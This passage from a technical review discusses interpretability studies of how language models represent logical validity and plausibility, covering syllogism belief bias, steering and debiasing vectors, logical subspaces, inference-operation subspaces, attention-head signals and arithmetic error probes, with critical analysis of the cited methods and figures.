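| Invalid, believable conclusion | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | 67.50% | 32.50% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. | 98.04% | 1.96% |

The *content effect* (CE) is the average loss of accuracy when plausibility points to the wrong verdict:

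$$\text{CE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{v^+,p^+} - A_{v^+,p^-}) + (A_{v^-,p^-} - A_{v^-,p^+})\big]$$

*A* is the accuracy in one of the four groups, *v* stands for validity and *p* for the plausibility of the conclusion. For Qwen2.5-32B,

$$\text{CE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1.0000 - 0.6092) + (0.9804 - 0.6750)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3908 + 0.3054) \approx 0.348$$

In the last column of the table, a believable conclusion raises the share of "valid" verdicts by 39 percentage points for valid arguments and by 31 points for invalid ones. The content effect is the average of these two differences. It would be 1 if plausibility alone determined the verdict and 0 if plausibility made no difference. A model that called every argument valid would score 0, so the content effect measures bias from plausibility and not the ability to judge validity.

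In the same column, Qwen2.5-32B judges valid arguments "valid" 67.5 points more often than invalid ones when the conclusion is believable, and 59 points more often when it is unbelievable. The average effect of validity is 63 points, compared with 35 for plausibility. The model's verdicts therefore depend on both properties, and nearly twice as much on validity, so it doesn't simply mistake one for the other.

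All ten models had a content effect in the zero-shot condition, from 0.063 in Qwen3-32B to 0.418 in Qwen2.5-7B, which accepted only 29% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Chain of thought greatly reduced the effect in most models, and the highest value with it was 0.147. The effect fell from 0.213 to below 0.02 in Qwen3-14B and to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B.

For valid arguments, the crossed design cannot separate the effect of a false conclusion from the effect of a false premise, whatever examples are used. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, because true premises would guarantee a true conclusion. In the example above, the premise "All canines are cats" is as absurd as the conclusion. A model that rejects such an argument may be reacting to the premise rather than the conclusion, as people do when they call an argument bad because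 a premise is absurd.

### Two similar directions

To find a validity direction, Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the last token before its answer. They then took the difference between the mean activations for arguments the model called valid and those it called invalid. For plausibility, they asked the model whether each of 1,056 conclusions, presented without premises, was true, and took the same difference between its "true" and "false" answers. They based both directions on the model's own verdicts because they wanted to study what the model takes to be valid or true.

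They tested the directions by steering against each answer. They subtracted the validity direction when the model had answered "valid" and added it when the model had answered "invalid". This flipped almost every answer in certain late layers and almost none in the early layers. The plausibility direction worked just as well on the true-or-false task.

The two directions were fairly close. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the average cosine between them was about 0.5 to 0.64 in the layers where steering flipped more than 75% of answers, which is an angle of 50–60°. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles.

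Some similarity might arise because both tasks have two possible answers and use the same animals and plants. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore computed directions for two control tasks. One was to decide whether a term such as "pines" is broader or narrower than another, using the same ten sets of terms, and the other was to decide whether a request was harmful or harmless. The cosines with the validity direction were 0.10 to 0.13 for one control and −0.12 to −0.17 for the other. These results are good evidence that neither the shared vocabulary nor the two-answer format produces the high cosine.

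### How much of the similarity comes from the method

The controls do not address the use of the model's verdicts as labels. In the zero-shot condition, arguments that a model classifies as valid have believable conclusions more often than those it classifies as invalid, so the validity direction partly reflects plausibility, as it would with any labels correlated with plausibility.

The published accuracies allow a rough estimate of this effect. The percentages for Qwen2.5-32B fit test groups of 75, 87, 120 and 102 arguments, in the order of the table, which add up to the expected 384. With these group sizes, 114 (67%) of the 169 arguments the model called valid had believable conclusions, compared with 81 (38%) of the 215 it called invalid.

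Now take the model *h* = *va* + *cb* from the earlier discussion of correlated labels, but let *c* be +1 for a believable conclusion and −1 for an unbelievable one. The directions *a* and *b* are at right angles and equally strong. Between the arguments called valid and those called invalid, the average of *v* differs by 1.20 and the average of *c* by 0.60. The estimated validity direction and its cosine with the true plausibility direction are

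$$\theta = 1.20\,a + 0.60\,b, \qquad \cos(\theta, b) = \frac{0.60}{\sqrt{1.20^2 + 0.60^2}} \approx 0.45$$

So a model with perfectly separate signals could produce a cosine of 0.45, not far below the reported values. Using the true validity labels instead of the verdicts, the cosine in this example would be −0.08. The estimate of 0.45 assumes the two signals are equally strong, and a weaker plausibility signal would give a lower cosine. Even so, a cosine based on verdicts can't by itself show that a model merges validity with plausibility. The within-group averaging described earlier would remove this source of similarity.

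Verdicts depend much less on plausibility when models use chain of thought. The same calculation with the chain-of-thought accuracies of Qwen2.5-32B gives a cosine of 0.04, so if the labels fully explained the similarity, it should have nearly disappeared. But across the ten models, Bertolazzi and colleagues found no significant difference between the cosines with and without chain of thought (*p* = 0.625). Something besides the labels must keep the directions close, at least when the model reasons before it answers.

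### A shared signal for acceptance

One possible explanation is that the two directions are similar because both represent a general decision to accept or reject, whatever evidence led to it. The model accepts what it has just read when it answers "valid" or "true", and rejects it when it answers "invalid" or "false". The activation is recorded at the last token before the answer, and steering works only in late layers, where the model may already have settled on its reply. After a chain of thought, the model has usually written out its conclusion before that token.

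This would explain why the cosine stays high even though chain of thought removes most of the bias. The reasoning changes which arguments the model accepts, but not the signal for acceptance. It would also explain the low cosines for the control tasks, since neither "hypernym" (a broader term) nor "harmless" means that a claim is correct.

A better control would be a third correctness task that involves neither syllogisms nor facts about the world, such as judging whether a sum is right. If the direction for this task were as close to the validity direction as the plausibility direction is, the similarity would have little to do with plausibility in particular. The model could also answer "A" or "B", with the meanings of the letters swapped halfway through. This would remove anything tied to particular answer words, though an abstract signal for acceptance would remain.

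Bertolazzi and colleagues list their focus on a single token as a limitation. They suggest tracking both properties through the whole chain of thought to find out why reasoning reduces the bias without separating the directions.

### Steering across tasks

The next experiment applied each direction to the other task. In nearly all the models, adding or subtracting the plausibility direction in some late layers flipped more than 75% of validity verdicts, and the validity direction flipped true-or-false answers at a similar rate. The exception was Qwen3-4B, at about 50%. This is evidence against selective control, one of the three claims set out earlier, because pushing along one direction also changes judgements about the other property.

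The cosine between the two directions makes this result less surprising. The validity direction is the average activation for "valid" minus the average for "invalid". If the plausibility direction is about as long and the cosine is 0.6, adding it moves the activation 60% of the distance between the two averages, measured along the validity direction. That is past the midpoint and may be enough to flip the verdict. Successful transfer confirms that later layers respond to whatever the two directions share, but it can't show whether that shared part is plausibility, a general "yes", or plausibility that entered through the labels.

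Transfer also worked with chain of thought, even though believable conclusions had little effect on the verdicts there. Steering along the plausibility direction can therefore change a verdict when actual plausibility hardly does, which weakens the case that plausibility biases the answer through the shared direction.

### Does similarity predict bias?

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tested whether models with more similar directions have a larger content effect. Ten models, two conditions and three wordings of the prompt give 60 combinations. They dropped three in which a small model had answered directly on most prompts despite instructions to reason, and fitted a regression to the remaining 57:

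$$\text{CE} \approx -0.260 + 0.557\,s + 0.188\,z$$

Here *s* is the average cosine between the validity and plausibility directions, and *z* is 1 for zero-shot prompts and 0 for chain of thought. The regression also includes a small offset for each model. The coefficient of *s* is statistically significant (*p* = 0.017) but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.100 to 1.014.

At a cosine of 0.6, the formula predicts a content effect of 0.26 without chain of thought and 0.07 with it. The cosine would have to fall by 0.34 to reduce the content effect as much as chain of thought does, and that is more than twice the range of values in the two main models. Similarity may matter, but it explains much less of the variation than whether the model reasons first.

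The labelling problem could also produce a relationship like this. If a model's verdicts depend more on plausibility, the validity direction estimated from them contains more plausibility, which raises the cosine. In the earlier calculation, with *a* and *b* at right angles, the estimated cosine was 0.45 for Qwen2.5-32B (content effect 0.348) and 0.19 for Qwen3-14B (content effect 0.213). Under this explanation, the biased verdicts would cause the similarity rather than result from it. Repeating the regression with directions based on true labels would help distinguish the two explanations.

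### The debiasing vector

The last experiment tried to remove the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the activations over all the validity questions and subtracted the average over all the plausibility questions:

$$u = \mu_V - \mu_P$$

They then added 1.5 times this vector at a single layer while the model judged validity. They describe this as "disentangling" the two concepts. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, and accuracy rose slightly from 81.62% to 82.21%. In Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043, and reported accuracy rose from 86.54% to 96.70%.

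This last accuracy is doubtful. The main results table gives the same figure, 96.70%, for Qwen3-14B with chain of thought, while an appendix gives 98.47% for that condition. If the debiased model answered all 384 test arguments, no combination of correct-answer counts in the four groups gives both an accuracy of 96.70% and a content effect of 0.043, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong. The match with the chain-of-thought result suggests that the accuracy was copied by mistake. Bertolazzi and colleagues still say in their July 2026 abstract that debiasing improves accuracy. For the two main models, the only remaining support for this is the 0.6-point gain in Qwen2.5-32B.

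The intervention barely raised that model's overall accuracy, but it spread the errors more evenly across the four groups. Overall accuracy is the average over those groups, so adding half the content effect gives the accuracy on arguments where judging by plausibility gives the correct verdict, and subtracting half gives the accuracy on arguments where it gives the wrong one. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 85.8% on the first kind of argument and rose from 64.2% to 78.6% on the second.

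It also can't have removed plausibility from the activations, because the same vector goes into every one of them. For any two arguments with activations *h*₁ and *h*₂,

$$(h_1 + 1.5u) - (h_2 + 1.5u) = h_1 - h_2$$

After the vector is added, activations at that layer still distinguish believable from unbelievable conclusions, and a newly trained linear probe would separate them as well as before. The vector can only change how later layers respond. It might make the model treat the input more like a validity question or move the threshold for saying "valid". The vector also contains every other average difference between the two tasks, including whether premises are present and which answer words are requested.

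Bertolazzi and colleagues chose the layer based on the accuracy and content effect it produced, and chose the factor of 1.5 by trying five values on the two main models. The reported reductions are therefore probably somewhat overstated.

### Steering according to the argument's validity

If applying the same intervention to every argument mainly replaces one kind of error with another, an intervention that varies with the argument might work better. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) developed one in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms covering every combination of validity and plausibility, and used eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Linear probes for validity and for plausibility both worked best about three quarters of the way through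 the layers, so Valentino and colleagues intervened there.

Valentino and colleagues' basic steering vector is the average activation on arguments the model judged correctly minus the average on those it judged wrongly. Adding a fixed multiple of it helped most of the models, raising accuracy in Llama 3.2 1B, for example, from 58% to 74%. But no multiple improved the zero-shot results of Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen 2.5 3B. In these models, steering in one direction generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, and steering in the opposite direction improved it on invalid ones. The vector was meant to represent correct judgement, but it largely changed how readily the model answered "valid".

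K-CAST chooses the sign of the steering separately for each argument. It stores activations from training arguments with their true validity labels, and for a new argument it finds the most similar stored activations. If most of these are labelled valid, it steers the model towards a "valid" verdict, and otherwise it steers the other way. Accuracy rose from 77.79% to 92.60% in Llama 3.2 3B but stayed at about 85.3% in Qwen 2.5 3B.

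The Llama result is more relevant to separate encoding. The method corrected so many verdicts that the vote must often have identified an argument's true validity when the model's own verdict was wrong. The activations therefore contained information about validity that the model failed to use. This fits the finding that probes and verdicts can disagree, and it makes it less likely that the model represents validity and plausibility as a single signal.

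This result does not show that the model computes validity in any general sense. The validity of a syllogism depends only on its pattern of "all", "some", "no" and repeated terms. If the training and test arguments share patterns, the stored activations nearest to a test argument may come from arguments with the same pattern, so their labels would also be correct for the test argument. A list of valid patterns would give the same labels. Ruling this out would require test arguments whose patterns never appear among the stored examples.

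An outside classifier trained on true labels determines the direction of the steering, so the improvement does not mean that the model became better at reasoning. The simpler steering with a fixed vector had mixed effects on other reasoning tasks. On ProntoQA, a set of artificial deduction problems, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.6% in Llama 3.2 1B but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% in Gemma 2 9B.

Valentino and colleagues also report that the content effect of Llama 3.2 3B fell from 17.50 to 4.04 percentage points. Bertolazzi and colleagues use the same name for their metric but define it differently. Valentino and colleagues average two accuracy gaps, one between plausible and implausible arguments and the other between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility. A general tendency to say "valid" therefore increases their metric, so the figures from the two papers are not comparable.

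### Truth that depends on the premises

So far, plausibility has meant the plausibility of a statement on its own. But a model reads an argument's conclusion after its premises, and may judge the conclusion's truth in light of them. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether directions that separate true statements from false ones are sensitive to such context.

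One dataset used by Schouten and colleagues consists of school science questions with supporting facts as premises. One question is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The premises, that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there, support the answer "December" and contradict "June". The researchers trained probes on the answers without any premises, then tested the probes with the premises added.

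In Llama 2 7B, a difference-in-means probe assigned answers an average probability of 0.49 of being correct when there were no premises. Supporting premises raised this to 0.71, and contradicting ones lowered it to 0.31. So a direction learned from statements without premises also responded to whether the preceding text supported them. But premises taken from elsewhere changed the probability by about 80% as much as relevant ones did, and strings of random characters by about 70%. Training the probe with premises present made it more sensitive to relevant premises and reduced these errors, but they remained above 50%.

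Schouten and colleagues also shifted the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" in Llama 2 13B. Answers that the premises supported became less probable, and those they contradicted became more probable, as would be expected if the model uses its assessment of the premises to assess the conclusion. The largest change was about 10 percentage points, so this process can be only part of how the model draws the inference. The models studied are also several generations old.

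These results suggest another explanation for the similarity between the validity and plausibility directions in syllogisms. A model might represent how acceptable a statement is, given its training and the text so far. Without premises, a conclusion's acceptability would be its plausibility. After premises, it would also depend on how well they support the conclusion. The two directions would then overlap because both contain this signal, and the content effect would arise when the premises fail to override what the model learned about dogs and cats in training.

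Models may learn such a combination from ordinary text. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that most valid arguments in training data also have true premises, so few have false conclusions.

Arguments about invented things could help separate the explanations. "All blickets are daxes; all daxes are wugs; so all blickets are wugs" is valid, but its conclusion is neither believable nor unbelievable. A validity direction computed from correctly labelled arguments like this couldn't pick up plausibility from the examples. If it still pointed the same way as the direction for true statements about dogs and cats, the overlap would have to come from the model itself, either from a general signal for acceptance or from a representation of what is true given the premises.

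## A small subspace for conditional inference

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, tested two models on thousands of short arguments, half of which used invented words. One or two of the roughly 4,000 dimensions at a middle layer were enough to judge the arguments almost perfectly, and removing them reduced the models' accuracy to chance. Kean and Boix-Adsera compare the result to a network for formal reasoning that Kean and others had found in the human brain. A less ambitious reading is that these dimensions hold the model's verdict, or even its choice of reply, after other parts of the model have computed it.

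### Four argument forms

Each argument has a rule, a fact and a conclusion. The "if" part of a rule is its *antecedent* and the "then" part is its *consequent*. The fact can affirm or deny either part, which gives four forms. With the rule "If the lamp is small, then it is blue", they are:

| Form | Fact | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The lamp is small. | The lamp is blue. | yes |
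| Denying the antecedent | The lamp is not small. | The lamp is not blue. | no |
| Affirming the consequent | The lamp is blue. | The lamp is small. | no |
| Modus tollens | The lamp is not blue. | The lamp is not small. | yes |

The two invalid forms fail because the rule allows large blue lamps. An argument is valid if its fact affirms the antecedent or denies the consequent, and invalid if its fact denies the antecedent or affirms the consequent. So to predict validity, a model has to combine whether the fact affirms or denies with which part of the rule it concerns, since neither feature is enough alone.

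Kean and Boix-Adsera wrote each form with a plain rule and with a negated one ("then it is not blue"), which makes eight conditions. They combined every condition with 96 sets of words, 48 in ordinary English and 48 in pronounceable invented words, and with 14 families of sentence templates. Some templates use "if" or "whenever", while others are less like ordinary conditionals, such as "Being little guarantees that the cube is yellow" or a statement that one set is a subset of another. After removing 32 items in which a noun and a verb shared a stem, they had 10,720 arguments, 2,680 for each combination of validity and rule type.

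The crossing leaves one surface cue in place, because with a negated rule, only the valid conclusions contain a negation. For example, given the rule "If the lamp is small, then it is not blue", the valid conclusions are "not blue" (from "small") and "not small" (from "blue"), and the invalid ones are "blue" (from "not small") and "small" (from "not blue"). A classifier using only this cue would get the half of the dataset with negated rules right and could guess on the other half, for an accuracy of 75%. The models scored well above that, so the cue can't account for their verdicts, but it could contribute to a probe's accuracy at layers where the probe is only moderately good.

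### Searching for the smallest sufficient subspace

The *minimal viable subspace* method asks how many dimensions of a layer's activations a model needs for a given task. It replaces each activation *h* with

$$h' = \mu + UU^{\top}(h - \mu)$$

Here μ is the average activation over unrelated text, and *U* is a matrix whose *k* columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The number *k* is the *rank* of the subspace. The product *U*ᵀ(*h* − μ) gives *k* coordinates, which measure how far the activation lies from the average along each direction. Multiplying by *U* turns them back into a full-length vector. Suppose μ = (1, 1), *h* = (4, 5) and the only direction is (1, 0). The difference from the average is (3, 4), the projection keeps (3, 0), and adding μ back gives the new activation, (4, 1).

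The method applies this projection to every token at one layer and lets the remaining layers run normally. It then searches for the *U* that changes the model's reply least, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(U) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_U(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big], \qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where *p* is the unmodified model's probability for each possible next token after the prompt *x*, and *p*ᵤ is the same with the projection in place. KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. If the original model is certain of its reply and the projected one is split evenly between two replies, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69.

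The search starts from a random subspace, then repeats 1,600 steps of measuring the loss on 16 prompts and slightly adjusting the subspace's directions, without changing the language model. Kean and Boix-Adsera ran it at 15 depths and several ranks in Qwen3-8B (36 layers, 4,096 dimensions) and Gemma-4-12B (48 layers, 3,840 dimensions). Both models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

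The loss contains no validity labels. It rewards a subspace for preserving the model's verdicts, including any wrong ones.

The smallest rank that preserved performance fell with depth, reaching two dimensions in the middle layers. These ranks are upper bounds, because the search can miss a smaller solution. In Qwen3-8B, a single coordinate accounts for 99.98% of the variance from layer 6 onward, and at layers 6 to 14 the loss stayed near ln 2 at every rank tested. Forcing two dominant coordinates into the subspace reduced the loss at layer 6 from about 0.67 to 0.0034, so the high loss there came from the search and not from a lack of dimensions.

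### Keeping the subspace and removing it

The main results come from a rank-2 subspace at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B and a rank-1 subspace at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B. Kean and Boix-Adsera tested both subspaces on three sets of 256 arguments. The first set put new words into templates used in the search, the second used three template families absent from the search, and the third used invented words. The search had used only English words.

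Accuracy on the three sets, averaged over the two models, was 0.97 to 0.99 without intervention and 0.96 to 0.99 with only the subspace kept. To remove the subspace, they replaced *UU*ᵀ with *I* − *UU*ᵀ, which would turn (4, 5) into (1, 5) in the example above. Accuracy fell to chance (0.50 or 0.51). The subspace works for different wordings and for words with no meaning, which is good evidence that it does not depend on particular subject matter.

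The other tasks showed the opposite pattern. They included recalling words from a list, naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, multiplying one-digit numbers, and answering MMLU exam questions from 57 subjects. Removing the subspace hardly changed accuracy on these tasks, while keeping only the subspace reduced it to chance or below. The same was true of predicting ordinary text.

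This double dissociation is easier to obtain than it looks. Keeping only 2 of 4,096 dimensions would ruin almost any task for which those two were not chosen, and removing 2 would barely affect most tasks. Keeping so little also puts the later layers in a state that never arises in normal use. The drop to chance after removal is the informative result. Jiang's experiments showed that a model can often do without a probe's direction because it also has the information elsewhere. Here nothing else at that layer made up for the loss, even though Kean and Boix-Adsera chose the subspace for what it preserved, not for the damage its removal would do.

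It is also unclear how specific the subspace is to conditional arguments. Both interventions affected the multi-step deductions in PrOntoQA, which suggests that the two kinds of inference overlap, but that the subspace doesn't contain everything the longer deductions need. The MMLU score could hide a similar overlap because it is an average over 59 sources, three of which test logic. If accuracy on all three fell from 80% to 50%, the average would fall by only 1.5 points.

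### The inference or its result

The subspace at layer 22 only has to contain the information that later layers still need. Working out whether an argument is valid seems to require more than one or two dimensions, but if earlier layers have already computed the answer, a single number can represent it.

The probe results fit this account. Kean and Boix-Adsera trained linear probes at each layer to predict which part of the rule the fact concerns, whether the fact affirms or denies it, and whether the argument is valid. Accuracy on all three rose through the middle layers and was nearly perfect by layer 21 in Qwen3-8B and layer 24 in Gemma-4-12B. In Qwen, validity could therefore be decoded almost perfectly just before the layer where two dimensions were enough.

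In Qwen's two-dimensional subspace, a straight line separates the valid forms from the invalid ones, so the subspace contains the result of the inference. No straight line could do this if the two dimensions held only the ingredients of the inference, with one encoding which part of the rule the fact concerns and the other encoding whether the fact affirms or denies it. The four forms would then lie at the corners of a square, with the two valid forms diagonally opposite.

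The result for Gemma is less clear. Its one-dimensional subspace works at layer 21, three layers before the probes are nearly perfect, and in a two-dimensional version the activations form clusters that correspond to the argument forms. The method keeps one number per token, so projecting a 70-token prompt leaves 70 numbers, and later layers could combine a number from the fact with one from the conclusion. Applying the projection at every token but keeping the coordinate only at the last one would test this. If the verdicts stayed the same, the last token would already contain the result.

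Every prompt told the model to answer 1 for valid and 2 for invalid, so the true label, the model's verdict and its reply nearly always coincided. At an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, the model gets only about three to eight of 256 arguments wrong, too few to establish whether the subspace tracks validity or the model's verdict.

To check whether the subspace merely controls the choice between "1" and "2", Kean and Boix-Adsera gave the models the same MMLU questions with the labels 1 and 2 and with A and B. Without any intervention, the choice of labels changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points. At the last layer tested in Qwen, removing the logic subspace reduced accuracy with 1 and 2 to 0% but did not affect accuracy with A and B. Accuracy could fall below 50% because any reply other than the permitted labels counted as wrong. At that depth, the subspace evidently controls the output of the digits.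 The contrast was weaker in Gemma, where accuracy fell somewhat in all the formats.

Removing the subspace at layer 22 did not hurt MMLU performance with either pair of labels. Kean and Boix-Adsera take this as evidence that the middle-layer subspace is specific to logic, but timing could produce the same result. The model may use the same direction to choose between 1 and 2 in every task, but do so earlier for conditional arguments than for exam questions. Removing the direction at layer 22 would then erase the model's answer to a conditional argument but not its answer to an exam question, which it would not have chosen yet. Answers to other tasks do seem to form later. With only the logic subspace kept, Qwen could first distinguish English sentences from strings of invented words at layer 26, and recall words from a list at layer 30. Both tasks use the labels 1 and 2.

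The model still replies with the right digit after the projection, which is another reason to suspect that the subspace contains something close to the reply. The projection applies to the instruction as well as the argument, so the later layers have almost no access to the statement that 1 means valid.

The label swap suggested for syllogisms would also help here. If the coordinates at layer 22 followed the digits after the swap, they would represent the reply rather than validity or the model's verdict on it. The published controls change the labels for MMLU, but not for the arguments.

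### From neutral content to belief

A model can't tell from its knowledge of the world whether a desk is pink, so these arguments show how it judges validity when plausibility doesn't interfere. Belief-laden content makes the task harder. In experiments by Bertolazzi and colleagues, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families judged 81% to 91% of syllogisms correctly when they answered immediately, with content effects of up to 0.218. The argument forms also differ, so content doesn't explain the whole gap from 97–99%, but models of this kind clearly show belief bias.

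High accuracy on neutral arguments fits the evidence from syllogisms that models don't simply substitute plausibility for validity. But it doesn't show where in the model plausibility affects the answer. Plausibility could distort the inference before the middle layers, so that the subspace already represents a believable but invalid argument as valid. It could also have its effect later, overriding a correct result.

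Testing the same subspace on conditional arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions would distinguish these cases. It would also elicit errors, which the model doesn't make on the neutral arguments. Suppose a model wrongly accepts an invalid argument because its conclusion is true. If the coordinates still indicate "invalid", the model has worked out validity but failed to use it in its answer. If they indicate "valid", either the conclusion's truth distorted the model's assessment of validity earlier, or the subspace represents only the verdict.

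The range of inferences is also narrow. The test sets use new words and templates but no new argument forms, so recognising known patterns could be enough to do well on them, as with syllogisms. A stricter test would be to fit the subspace to modus ponens and denying the antecedent, then evaluate it on the other two forms. And each problem gives the model a single rule and a single fact, both of which it has to accept, whereas a step in a chain of thought usually depends on several earlier steps, some of which may be wrong.

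### Different operations behind one label

The label "invalid" doesn't specify what is wrong with a reasoning step. Researchers can study the type of error separately from the label using natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The engineer completed the project" contradicts both "The engineer did not complete the project", because of a negation, and "The engineer abandoned the project", because of a word with the opposite meaning. Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas (2026), in *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?*, asked whether activations distinguish operations like these or only the labels they lead to.

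They used 1,800 pairs of hypotheses, 300 for each of six operations. One hypothesis in each pair followed from the premise, and the other differed from it by a single change, such as adding a negation or replacing a word with a more specific one. In four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, they subtracted the activation for the original hypothesis from that for the changed one. For each operation they then found the four directions along which these differences varied most. Their selectivity ratio for an operation *o* is

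$$\rho_o = \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert P_o \Delta_o \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert P_o \Delta_{\text{other}} \rVert^2}$$

where Δ is the difference in activation and *P*ₒ projects it onto the subspace for *o*. A ratio of 1 means that the subspace responds equally to all the operations. At the best layers, the average ratios were between 1.16 and 2.07, so the other operations still registered 48% to 86% as strongly as the right one. The subspaces are distinct but overlap a great deal. Aljaafari and colleagues subtract the average difference before looking for the directions, so a subspace can miss whatever an operation does in the same way every time. That may be why negation, which one would expect to have a very regular effect, had a ratio of about 1.

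A classifier that used all the subspaces together identified the operation with 85% to 99.9% accuracy. Three of the operations always led to "contradiction" and the other three always led to "neutral", so a classifier given only the label would be right a third of the time. The activations therefore contain much more information than the label, but some of it may just reflect the wording. Negation usually adds "not", for instance, and in Qwen2.5-3B one set of activations gave its best result, 96%, at the second layer, where the model has done very little processing. Aljaafari and colleagues include a comparison with random subspaces, but it does not rule out this explanation.

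Aljaafari and colleagues also steered the models with these directions, which changed the predicted label in three of the four. The exception, Gemma-3-4B, had the highest selectivity ratio, so steering can fail even when the subspace is clearly separated. Because each operation has only one label, the directions that worked might represent the label and not the operation. To test this, they applied each operation's direction to examples of the other operations. The effect exceeded that of a random direction by at most 11 percentage points, and most differences were near zero. This is some evidence that the directions have separate effects, although the figures are averaged over all layers and include Gemma-3-4B, which barely responded to any steering.

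At least one of the labels is doubtful. For the operation that makes a word more general, the example changes "hired new engineers" to "hired new staff" and gives the new label as "neutral". But a company that hired engineers did hire staff, so the premise still entails the hypothesis. If many of the 300 pairs have this problem, steering towards "neutral" would steer the model towards the wrong label.

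### Attention heads that beat the model's answer

The models in Kean and Boix-Adsera's study were nearly always right, which makes a signal for validity harder to distinguish from the model's verdict than it would be in a model that is often wrong. In *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues (2025) looked for a validity signal in individual attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. A head computes a *query* vector and a *key* vector for every token. The dot product of a later token's query with an earlier token's key helps determine how much information moves from the earlier token to the later one.

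The prompt gives some premises and a statement, and the model has to answer "true" or "false". For head *h* in layer *l*, the score of an answer *a* is

$$S^{(l,h)}(a) = q_a^{(l,h)} \cdot k_s^{(l,h)}$$

where *q*ₐ is the query for the answer word and *k*ₛ is the key for the token that ends the statement. Whichever answer has the higher score counts as the head's prediction. Using 600 deduction problems about invented categories, Tulchinskii and colleagues selected the heads that predicted best, then tested five heads per model on two other datasets without further training. These are some of the accuracies, with the ranges covering problems that need different numbers of steps:

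| Source of the prediction | PARARULE Plus | Extended-Multi-LogiEval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, model's answer | 45–52% | 48–52% |
| Layer 22, head 26 | 55–74% | 51–54% |
| Layer 22, head 16 | 24–34% | 47–53% |
| Layer 21, head 12 | 45–52% | 57–77% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, model's answer | 62–65% | 48–51% |
| Layer 22, head 9 | 71–80% | 24–45% |

The 7-billion-parameter model's answers were close to chance, while some of its heads did much better. As in Valentino and colleagues' K-CAST experiment, the model contained information about validity that its answers didn't reflect. But DeepSeek's model normally reasons at length before it answers, and here it had to reply with one word, so the test may understate how well the model can use that information.

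Head 9 of the smaller model was right on 71% to 80% of one dataset but wrong on most of the other. Its lowest accuracy there was 24%, so reversing every prediction would have given 76%. A signal for validity should not change sign between datasets. This may have happened because the second dataset uses "yes" and "no" in place of "true" and "false", in which case the score depends partly on the answer words.

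Removing these heads had only a small effect. On one-step problems that used only modus ponens, Llama 3.1 8B was right 86.3% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 81.4% without its ten best heads, and to an average of 84.7% without ten random ones. With one irrelevant premise added, the difference was larger, 73.4% against 83.8%. But on one-step problems that drew on all six rules of inference in the dataset, removing the ten best heads raised accuracy from 60.2% to 63.8%. Tulchinskii and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the model probably contribute to the reasoning and continue to work without these heads.

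## Arithmetic steps: the number written and the number that is right

An arithmetic step lets researchers study two numbers as well as whether the step is valid. In "3 × 12 = 38", the number written, 38, is part of the step's content, and 36 is the number that would make the step valid. Researchers can train a separate probe for each. If an activation contains both numbers, the two probes should output different numbers whenever the model makes a mistake.

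### Two digits in one activation

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tried this on additions such as "327 + 471". Their main model, Gemma 2 2B, writes numbers one digit at a time, and they studied only the first digit of each sum. The model got 3,329 of about 320,000 sums below 1,000 wrong (1.04%), and all but one of these had a wrong first digit. For 800 sums, half of which the model got wrong, they recorded the activation at the equals sign, before the model had written any of the answer.

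One of their probes treats the digits as points on a circle, like the hours on a clock. It projects the activation *h* onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle:

$$\theta = \text{atan2}(w_1 \cdot h,\; w_2 \cdot h), \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{10\,\theta}{2\pi}$$

In the circular probe, an angle of π, or 180°, gives the digit 5. This probe worked about as well as both a small neural network and a logistic regression with a separate direction for each digit. A probe that read the digit as a single quantity, *w* · *h* + *b*, did badly at every layer. In the last few of the model's 26 layers, the three successful probes predicted with about 92% accuracy which digit the model was about to write. When Sun and colleagues trained them to predict the correct digit instead, accuracy was again above 90%.

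Since half the sums are wrong, a probe that read only the model's own digit would find the true digit half the time. To reach 90% overall, a probe must find the true digit in at least 80% of the wrong sums, even if it makes no mistakes on the correct ones. The activations must therefore contain information about the right digit in most cases where the model writes a wrong one.

The probe might be adding the two numbers in the question itself. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained probes at layer 5 to read the digits of both numbers, and these probes were 88% to 100% accurate. Probes for the sum succeeded only in much later layers, so access to the two numbers does not seem to be enough for a probe to find their sum. The check isn't decisive, because 560 training examples may be too few for a probe to learn addition, and a later layer might contain a partly finished sum that the probe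 completes. Sun and colleagues think the activations hold partial, noisy information about the right result, which the probe refines but the model may fail to decode fully.

### Comparing the two digits

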